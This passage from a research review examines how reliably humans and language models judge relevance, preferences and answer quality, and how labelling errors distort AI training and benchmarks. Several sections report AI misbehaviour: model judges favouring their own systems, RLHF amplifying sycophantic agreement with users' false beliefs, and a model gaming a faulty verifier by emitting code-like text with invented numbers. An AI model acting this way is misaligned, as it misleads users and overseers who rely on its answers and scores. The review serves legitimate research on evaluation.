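UMBRELA was also more lenient. It rejected about 108 passages per topic as unrelated to the question, while people rejected 172. For a question about the changes Marius made in Rome, UMBRELA gave the top score to a passage that described him in a series of clues without naming him, and the assessor rejected it. But the assessors made mistakes too. One gave the top score to a passage about cancer among people of Eastern European descent, when the question was about the east coast, presumably of the United States. The researchers had no second set of human judgments, so they couldn't show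 whether UMBRELA differed from an assessor more than another person would have.

A lenient judge affects some scores more than others. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tests model judges on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, also reports a bias toward marking documents relevant. The model's judgments were good enough to compare systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents first, but not on plain precision or recall in the top ten. Of these measures, recall matters most in a legal production.

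### When the judge and the system share a model

Ian Soboroff, who helps run TREC and co-authored the UMBRELA study, had argued against the fully automatic approach in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz object that a model that judges relevance is no different in principle from a model that ranks search results, so any team can use the judge's method as the last step of its own system. The WaterlooClarke team did this at TREC to show the problem.

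Suppose a collection contains 100 relevant documents. A language model accepts 90 of them and also accepts 60 irrelevant ones. System A uses this model to choose documents, so it returns those 150. System B uses a better method and returns exactly the 100 relevant documents. If the same language model also makes the answer key, its 60 mistakes become correct answers, and the ten relevant documents it missed become irrelevant:

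| | Recall and precision, true answers | Recall and precision, model's key |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90%, 60% | 100%, 100% |
| System B | 100%, 100% | 60%, 90% |

The worse system gets a perfect score, and the better one loses points wherever it corrects the model.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) already describes this circularity, but it also raises the question of whether it matters who made a judgment if nobody can tell a model's judgments from a person's. It matters if the remaining differences between model and human judgments favor particular systems, and later work shows that they do. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) describes judges built from re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results. Each judge tended to give the highest scores to its own re-ranker and to others in the same family.

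A judge can show this kind of favoritism and still have a high tau. If it ranked the 77 TREC runs correctly but moved one favored run from 21st place to first, only 20 pairs would change order and tau would still be 0.986. The UMBRELA results are therefore good evidence that the judge was reliable for most of those runs, but weak evidence that it would be fair to a system built on the same model.

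### Repeated runs and several models

Language models can be far more consistent than people. Even experts such as Losey and Christman contradicted some of their own decisions, while a model with randomness turned off will usually repeat its answer. Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks* that the choice of randomness settings had little effect on how well models found documents covered by attorney-client privilege.

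Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a person misses 20% of relevant documents at random, two independent readings will together find 96%. If a model misses 20% because it misinterprets the protocol, it will miss the same documents every time, and a hundred runs will still find only 80%. Huffman and colleagues improved accuracy with a method that exploits the remaining randomness in the model's answers, but such a method can't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run.

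Asking several different models should help more if they make different mistakes, but often they make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had been independent and each right 70% of the time, a majority vote would have been right on about 95%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

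*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a similar pattern on a test of more than 12,000 general questions, most with ten options. All 37 models failed on 160 questions. They all gave the same wrong answer on one of those questions, and 36 of them did on each of six others.

Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem, because they can make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. If this continues, models may become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

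These figures come from multiple-choice tests and don't carry over directly to relevance. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that both misjudge a document always agree. What matters is how often they misjudge the same documents. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

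n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 15 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2, which is the result for two models with uncorrelated errors.

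## How much do the people who judge AI outputs agree?

Developers usually test a model grader by comparing its judgments with people's. If the people often disagree, even a perfect grader will seem to make many mistakes. A grader's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree on the same task.

### Choosing between two answers

In OpenAI's early experiments, labelers often disagreed with the researchers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a labeler and a researcher picked the same text 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. They were choosing the best of several texts, so chance agreement was below 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that, because of this mismatch, the resulting model wrote summaries that the labelers liked but the researchers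 considered fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged good, so their role was like that of a Topic Authority in a document review. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, trained them on shared examples, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers then agreed with researchers on pairs of summaries from one early model at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

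Two later projects covered a much wider range of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings from about 40 contractors. These contractors had passed a test that measured how well they recognized harmful outputs and the preferences of different groups, and how closely their judgments matched the researchers'. For comparison, OpenAI also hired contractors from the same vendors without testing them.

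Anthropic relied mostly on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they chose workers for how well they wrote, not for how often they agreed with anyone else. They checked agreement only afterward, on about 320 pairs of answers.

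Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, so for labelers and researchers in the summary study

kappa = (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

The same calculation gives these results:

| Project | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Labelers and researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
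| Summaries, 2020 | Labelers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Tested labelers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Untested labelers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

Most of these kappas are close to the average of 0.47 among the seven legal review teams, and Anthropic's is close to the 0.24 between the two new Verizon teams. The comparison somewhat favors the AI judges, because a choice between two answers is balanced by design and the researchers left out some close calls. Stiennon and colleagues excluded pairs on which either person was indifferent, and Anthropic excluded pairs on which the worker had only the weakest preference.

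The figures don't show whether the labelers made mistakes. If every pair of summaries had one better answer and labelers erred independently, 72% agreement would mean that each labeler was right about 83% of the time:

0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72

If labelers and researchers each pick the better summary 83% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three labelers will agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, so this model fits well. But the predicted agreement would be the same if nobody made a mistake and 83% of readers preferred one summary in each pair while 17% preferred the other.

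Discussion raised agreement between the researchers to about 95%, but as with Toth and Desamito, that doesn't show that their judgments became more accurate.

### Physicians checking medical answers

Recent tests often ask experts whether an answer meets a written criterion, which is closer to a reviewer's decision about an email. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is the largest example. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Each case paired one AI answer with one of 34 criteria. Of these cases, 94% were judged by two physicians each, and the rest by up to five.

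Pairs of physicians agreed on 77.5% of the 29,511 cases. But the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with a physician almost as often as another physician would. The physicians' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.38.

HealthBench avoids this problem by reporting macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The grader that always answers "met" would score about 0.44. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model HealthBench used as its grader, scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes a check on 3,000 of the physicians' judgments, in which GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other.

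GPT-4.1 could therefore replace a typical physician on this task about as well as a second physician could. That doesn't make it as reliable as a panel of physicians. Nobody can say whether it was right on the disputed cases, because most had one vote on each side.

Differences in threshold explain little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in the markings to physicians who were consistently strict or lenient, 15.8% to the criteria and 81.8% to everything else. They treat the last share mainly as noise in the physicians' judgment, but it also includes real differences between good and bad answers. For yes-or-no markings, the variation within a case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, so disagreement makes up

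(0.22 / 2) / 0.18 = 61%

of all the variation, where 0.18 is the total variance. Consistent strictness accounts for only about 4% of that disagreement. Between some of the seven legal teams, by contrast, a gap in how many documents they accepted forced 90% or more of the disagreements. Giving the physicians a common threshold would therefore help much less.

A separate group of physicians had sorted many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The graders disagreed in about 28% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but in only about 13% when medicine had no settled answer, and about the same when there was no uncertainty at all. A lawyer who can't tell what a one-word email refers to has a similar problem, and in both cases more context can reduce it. Even so, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

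Because no physician judged the same case twice, the study can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from the kind of inconsistency that Losey and Christman found in their own decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

Agreement also depends on which model's answers the physicians are judging. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, two groups of physicians independently graded the same answers. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, was below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, and in about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who measured agreement on one model's answers would need to measure it again for the next model.

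### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, covers 44 occupations, including law. People with experience in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's on 220 tasks. The graders saw the request and its reference files but were not told who had produced each version, though Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Three people graded each piece of AI work, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

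Graders could prefer the model's work (1), prefer the professional's (0) or call a tie (0.5). For two grades H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

When one grader calls a tie and the other has a preference, the pair counts as half an agreement. By this measure, the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time, after the researchers excluded 12 tasks it could not grade reliably.

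If chance agreement were 50%, the experts' kappa would be 0.42. It was probably lower, because some models usually lost, which raises chance agreement. For example, if a weak model loses 85% of its comparisons and there are no ties, two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, which they explain by the outputs being easier to tell apart. Higher chance agreement would also produce this pattern.

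The automated grader agreed with experts less when it judged the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favor their own answers. The gap can therefore be larger than the five-point average for the models that the grader's developer most wants to test.

GDPval averages the preferences of several professionals, and no single person has the final say on which version is better. In a law firm, the partner responsible for a client could choose between two drafts, and everyone else would then have a standard to follow. Averaging makes sense for estimating how often people in an occupation would accept a model's work, but it can't identify the right answer on a task where the professionals disagree.

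### Lawyers grading AI legal work

The nearest equivalent to the document review studies is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practicing lawyers judged answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting a transaction checklist or analyzing a court's order. Eleven of the lawyers came from two large US law firms and took part as pro bono work, and the other 40 were recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, following prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work.

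On some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. On others, they chose the better of two answers. When they compared answers, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they used the rubric, they gave the answer meant to be better a higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and took more than twice as long.

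The lawyers often disagreed. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Two lawyers chosen at random would agree less often, about 56% of the time if each picks the usual favorite two times in three. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers, so the 66.2% figure measures agreement about quality levels, not about identical texts. Yang and colleagues had deliberately made the levels hard to tell apart.

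Combining the lawyers' votes was much more accurate than relying on a single vote. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. This helps explain why the ranking from the combined comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order of the three levels.

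The intended order may not be the right standard, though. The answers meant to be better were usually longer, so the researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs with the difference in length reversed. The researchers estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the answers meant to be better. The lawyers may have valued the extra detail or just been impressed by it.

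OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the same tasks. Its rankings correlated with the lawyers' at an average of 0.38 when it compared answers and 0.20 when it used the rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.61 on comparisons. With only three quality levels per task, one swapped pair greatly changes a task's correlation, so these results don't show that the smaller model is the better judge.

Lawyers agree more when the criteria are narrow. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), attorneys wrote yes-or-no criteria for each research question, and an answer had to meet all of them to count as correct. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a review of legal grading, that attorneys checking 341 of these items had a kappa of 0.64 with each other. Three model graders had kappas of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority judgment of three attorneys.

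Nagl warns that these figures are not comparable, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose half the criteria are met and attorneys make mistakes independently. A kappa of 0.64 would mean that each attorney is right 90% of the time and that a majority of three is right 97% of the time. A fourth attorney would then have a kappa of about 0.76 with that majority, higher than any model's.

Agreement on individual criteria can also make a verdict on the whole answer look more reliable than it is. If an answer meets all ten of its criteria and a grader is right about each one 90% of the time, the grader will pass the answer only 35% of the time.

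Very high agreement can mean that the judges had little to disagree about. *LP-Eval* (2026) reports a score of 0.96 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, among experts who checked 200 AI-written statements of law. Only five of the statements were invalid, so an expert who approved all 200 would have judged 97.5% of them correctly while missing all five invalid ones.

Nagl also describes a Polish study of three AI-written judgments from an exam for the public procurement appeals board. The committee with the authority to decide had failed all three, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100 because of fundamental errors. An AI model given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points. Three judgments are a tiny sample, but none of them was a borderline case.

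### Taste, unclear tasks and mistakes

Grossman and Cormack concluded that most disagreement over documents was error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about people who compare chatbot answers. They studied two datasets that record each annotator's vote. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators favored different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats small differences as less serious than large ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

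The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have several causes, of which these were the most common:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
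| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and either could suit somebody. In another case, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other imitated its command prompt, and the request could be read either way.

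The percentages show how the disputed answers differed, but they are weaker evidence of why people disagreed. For example, an annotator might have preferred the shorter answer because the longer one contained a mistake. Three of the researchers independently labeled the causes of disagreement for 50 more pairs from each collection, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 and 0.58. Zhang and colleagues' reading has the same weakness as Grossman and Cormack's, because both sets of researchers decided afterward what other people had disagreed about.

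Each conclusion could still be right for its own task. Grossman and Cormack read decisions that broke written guidelines and that competing teams had chosen to appeal. Many of the chatbot disputes concern matters such as length, and annotators who are asked only to pick the better answer have no rule for these. A developer can add one, for example that the shorter answer is better if both are correct and complete. An annotator who then prefers the longer answer is making an error under that rule, even though some users would agree with the choice.

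Reward models' scores tend not to show these disputes. Zhang and colleagues found that when annotators disagreed about which of two answers was better, the models favored one about as strongly as when annotators agreed. This happened even when training included every annotator's vote and not just the majority's.

A study of Thai bar exam essays, also described by Nagl, found a similar tendency among model graders. Three examiners agreed fairly well where the grading rules were explicit, with an alpha of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement), but their overall alpha was only 0.36. On points the rules did not cover, 22 of 26 model graders gave scores in or near the range of the examiners' majority view. None reproduced the minority view, although it was defensible. Using several model graders would therefore have made the examiners' disagreement harder to see.

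### An answer key that needed repair

Experts can write down the wrong answer even when the right one doesn't depend on anyone's preference or authority. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI, which built it with the Center for AI Safety, says nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

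In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using experts and its own software. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI then did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%. The two audits may have used different standards, since an answer that some published research contradicts can still be right.

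The way the exam selected questions probably made the problem worse. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that gives the right answer will seem wrong if the key is mistaken. Suppose that 5% of the proposed answers are mistaken and that models can solve 80% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 proposals, the filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 with mistaken answers:

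50 / (190 + 50) = 21%

A small error rate among experts can therefore become a large one in the finished test. Something similar happens in document review when relevant documents are rare.

The exam's physics questions had problems too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of them, which found that 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

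FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically revises the exam, separating faults in the question, the answer and the written solution. The distinction matters because correcting the answer doesn't help if the question leaves out something needed to solve it. By October 2026 the exam's makers had also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*).

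A Topic Authority can't be wrong about relevance in quite this way, because the lawyer's ruling defines what counts as relevant. An expert who writes a chemistry question can be shown to be wrong by calculation, experiments or the literature, and the audits worked because they could use that evidence. Developers can sometimes go further by running a program or having a computer check a proof, although a program can pass its tests and still fail on an input the tests didn't cover.

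### From crowdworkers to professionals

As the work to be judged has become harder, developers have added specialists to the general crowd. Anthropic's early workers could chat about anything, and the researchers did not expect them to check many facts. Bai and colleagues report that the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. By 2025, GDPval required its experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants were selected to write tasks.

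General workers still judge some AI outputs, after more screening than before. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with a bachelor's degree through the online platform Prolific. They gave 50 people a test with obvious answers, kept 16 and paid them $16 an hour. Four people judged each pair of responses, and their average agreement was 67%.

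Specialists cost much more. For *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese legal test, three legal experts worked in turn on the reference answer and criteria for each item, and each received $44.10 to $73.50 per item. Yang and colleagues estimate the value of the time of the lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI at $125 an hour, which is not a record of their actual pay. The contract reviewers in the 2026 document review advertisement would earn $24 to $27 an hour for work that also requires a law license.

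Judges with stronger credentials have not agreed more often. Trained contractors agreed 72% to 77% of the time in 2020 and 2022, and GDPval's professionals agreed 70.8% of the time in 2025. But the 2020 contractors compared summaries of a few dozen words, while the professionals judged work that takes an expert seven hours on average, so the professionals could have been much better judges and still have agreed less often.

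Comparisons within a single project avoid part of this problem, but they don't show a clear benefit from more selective hiring either. InstructGPT's untested labelers agreed with each other slightly more than the tested ones did, even though the test had partly selected for agreement with the researchers. In HealthBench, physicians did not agree more on questions in their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged. In JudgmentBench, comparing answers had the smallest advantage over scoring them among the most senior lawyers.

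Changing the task can raise agreement more than these differences in hiring did. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), human graders judged whether a research report met a criterion. Their agreement with model graders was about 20 points higher when the options were "met" and "not met" than when they also included "partly met". Part of that rise is automatic, because two options leave fewer ways to disagree. Removing the third option also means graders can no longer record that a report partly met the criterion.

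None of these projects compared crowdworkers' and professionals' judgments of the same outputs with an independent answer key, so they can't show how much the higher pay improved accuracy. Computer programs would make a good test, because both groups could judge the same programs before anyone ran them, and running them would show which group was right more often.

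## Which checks make delegated judgments reliable enough to train or test AI?

Paying more for judges doesn't guarantee accuracy, so developers have to check the judgments they buy. The kind of error determines which checks are worth the money. Random mistakes weaken the signal a model learns from, but they partly cancel out over many judgments. When many judges make the same mistake, the model learns it, and training can then make it far more common.

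### What errors do in training

Suppose 80% of judges prefer the correct answer in a pair, and random slips reverse one recorded choice in five. The recorded share is then

(0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 68%

A reward model that fits these votes still scores the correct answer higher, but by 0.75 points instead of 1.39, which weakens the training signal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model stayed competitive after researchers corrupted 25% of its training labels at random. With that corruption, it scored 80% on a benchmark where guessing gives about 50%, compared with 53% when all its labels were random.

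A preference that judges share does not fade in this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false belief. They use a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(β × r)

Here r is the answer's reward score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a model initially agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half, and judges prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores 0.2 points higher. If β is 1, the trained model will agree 55% of the time, but if β is 10, it will agree 88% of the time. Collecting ten times as many votes from the same judges would only measure their 55% preference more precisely.

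Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

Small preferences in the training data can become strong biases in the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data behind several popular reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to add jargon and changed little else, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. Training on extra examples that penalized such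 features reduced disagreement across five features only from 39% to 33%. Corrections can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which removing a preference for length made reward models less accurate overall, because people sometimes want the longer answer.

The clearest evidence on random and systematic errors comes from training in which a program called a verifier checks each answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific faults to an accurate verifier for decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, the outcome depended on the word. If the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. If the word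 was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented number.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the scores as 86% with the accurate verifier, 64% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The collapse could happen even when the model rarely used the word at first, so a low error rate before training would not have protected against it. Human judges who work quickly may have similar weaknesses, such as accepting any answer that sounds confident.

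Training also tolerates random errors only up to a point. Gupta and Joshi describe one model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after clean training. Another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30%. In a separate study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

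Working conditions might create shared errors too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on preference data. If it is right, comparing raters who work under the same conditions would not reveal the shift.

Software can also learn a legal reviewer's mistakes. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes an Irish lawsuit involving over 300 million documents from a failed insurance company. Experienced barristers marked documents as relevant or not, and software learned from their markings which documents to show next. As the relevant documents ran out, most reviewers marked fewer and fewer as relevant. Reviewer J, one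 of a group of four, had developed a much broader idea of relevance. In batch 42, J marked 87% of documents as relevant, while the last of the other three marked 3%. J's markings would have led the software to keep selecting similar documents.

### What errors do to a test score

Errors in an answer key distort a test even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a system and the key are each right about 90% of yes-or-no items and make mistakes independently. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

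(0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 82%

The system therefore appears to be 82% accurate. A perfect system would appear to be 90% accurate, and a system that had learned to repeat all the key's mistakes would score 100%. An improvement in true accuracy from 90% to 95% would also look smaller, appearing as a rise from 82% to 86%.

The effect can be far larger when one answer is rare. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check each section of chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors, then had GPT-5 check the same sections. One possible answer key contained only the 1,339 sections on which all the human annotators agreed, and they had marked just six of those as errors. GPT-5 found five of the six, but its precision (the share of its flags that the key counted as errors) was 2%. After medical experts or fact-checkers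 ruled on the disputed sections, its precision was 90%. By the same rulings, an individual annotator had found only about 20% of the errors.

GPT-5's 90% is probably too high, because the experts examined sections chosen partly from its flags and read its comments. Precision and recall fell when the researchers scored new runs that had not contributed to the answer key, but those runs still found far more errors than an individual annotator did.

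### Agreement, votes and cost

If two reviewers are each 85% accurate on yes-or-no items and make mistakes independently, they agree 74.5% of the time:

(0.85 × 0.85) + (0.15 × 0.15) = 0.745

When they agree, they are right 97% of the time. A majority vote of three independent reviewers who are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time:

0.80³ + (3 × 0.80² × 0.20) = 89.6%

If all three get the same 20% of items wrong, the figure stays at 80%.

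The following illustration compares ways to label 10,000 items. It assumes that reviewers are 85% accurate and charge $1 a label, and that an expert who never makes a mistake charges $10.

| Design | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per item | $10,000 | 1,500 |
| Majority of three reviewers | $30,000 | about 608 |
| Two reviewers, with the expert ruling on conflicts | $45,500 | 225 |
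| Expert labels everything | $100,000 | 0 |

In the third design, the two reviewers cost $20,000, and settling their 2,550 disagreements costs another $25,500. The 225 remaining errors are the items both reviewers get wrong. Moving from one reviewer to this design costs about $28 per error removed. Having the expert label everything would remove the last 225 errors at about $242 each.

Both assumptions are generous. Suppose instead that the two reviewers misread the same 5% of items and make their other mistakes independently, so that each is still 85% accurate. Suppose also that the expert may be only 95% accurate. The third design then gives these results:

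| Reviewers' errors | Expert | Reviewers' agreement | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Faultless | 74.5% | $45,500 | 225 |
| Independent | 95% accurate | 74.5% | $45,500 | about 353 |
| Partly shared | Faultless | 82.1% | about $37,900 | about 605 |
| Partly shared | 95% accurate | 82.1% | about $37,900 | about 695 |

When reviewers share a misreading, they agree more often and the expert's bill falls, but their labels contain almost three times as many errors. A manager who tracks only agreement and cost would think the project had improved.

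An expert's mistakes also make it less attractive to have the expert label everything, which is the most expensive design. At 95% accuracy, the expert would leave 500 errors, compared with 353 if two independent reviewers labeled everything and the same expert decided only the conflicts. But experts are probably less accurate on disputed items than on ordinary ones. If the expert were 90% accurate on the conflicts, the cheaper design would leave 480 errors and be barely more accurate.

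### Calibration on settled items

Before the main work begins, the person with authority over the question can decide the answers for a set of items and write down the reasons. Reviewers label those items without seeing the answers, discuss their mistakes, and then label a new set. Supervisors can mix more items with known answers into later batches to check whether any reviewer's standard has changed.

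Testing reviewers on items with settled answers is the most direct way to find a misreading they all share, but a short test is imprecise. A reviewer who gets about 85% of 50 items right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 92%. Such a test can identify someone who is guessing, but it can't rank good reviewers. The test also needs to include borderline cases, since reviewers who agree on the easy ones may still have different thresholds.

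Reviewers who receive the same briefing still need to be tested for agreement. In the Irish case, pairs of barristers were briefed together. On one group of document requests, the first pair agreed on 89% of the documents they both reviewed. A different pair working on the same group of requests agreed on only 56%, although they had also discussed what should count.

Calibration can also improve training. If developers know how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, they can adjust the rewards to compensate. Gupta and Joshi estimated these error rates from labeled examples and report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. But one such adjustment failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes. Only rechecking the labels worked, because an average error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong.

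### Blind double marking and prompt feedback

Harbison and colleagues gave each barrister 10% of a partner's documents as well, so that they could compare the two sets of markings quickly. Across 12 reviews, agreement ranged from 56% to 97%. In five of them, solicitors who knew the case well also marked the shared documents as a quality check. The last column gives the agreement one would expect between the barristers if the solicitors were always right and the barristers made mistakes independently:

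| Group of requests | Two barristers | First barrister and solicitors | Second barrister and solicitors | Barristers, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first review | 89% | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 92% | 86% |
| 5 | 74% | 72% | 69% | 58% |
| 7 | 66% | 74% | 74% | 62% |
| 9 | 86% | 84% | 81% | 71% |

The barristers agreed with each other more than expected in every row. They may have had interpretations in common that the solicitors did not share, the solicitors may have made mistakes, or some documents may have been hard for both barristers. Harbison and colleagues ask whether the solicitors' check added much, since the solicitors disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. But if the solicitors were right, the client most needed to know about their disagreements with the barristers. The study can't settle this because nobody ruled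 on the disputed documents.

Double marking works best as an early warning that a reviewer's standard is drifting. Suppose a reviewer marks 200 documents a day and a partner independently marks 20 of them. If they normally agree 90% of the time, they will disagree on five or more of the 20 on only about 4% of days. If the reviewer's standard drifts until they agree 70% of the time, that will happen on about 76% of days, so the supervisor would usually notice within a day or two. Harbison and colleagues found that their checks revealed drift quickly but did not stop it.

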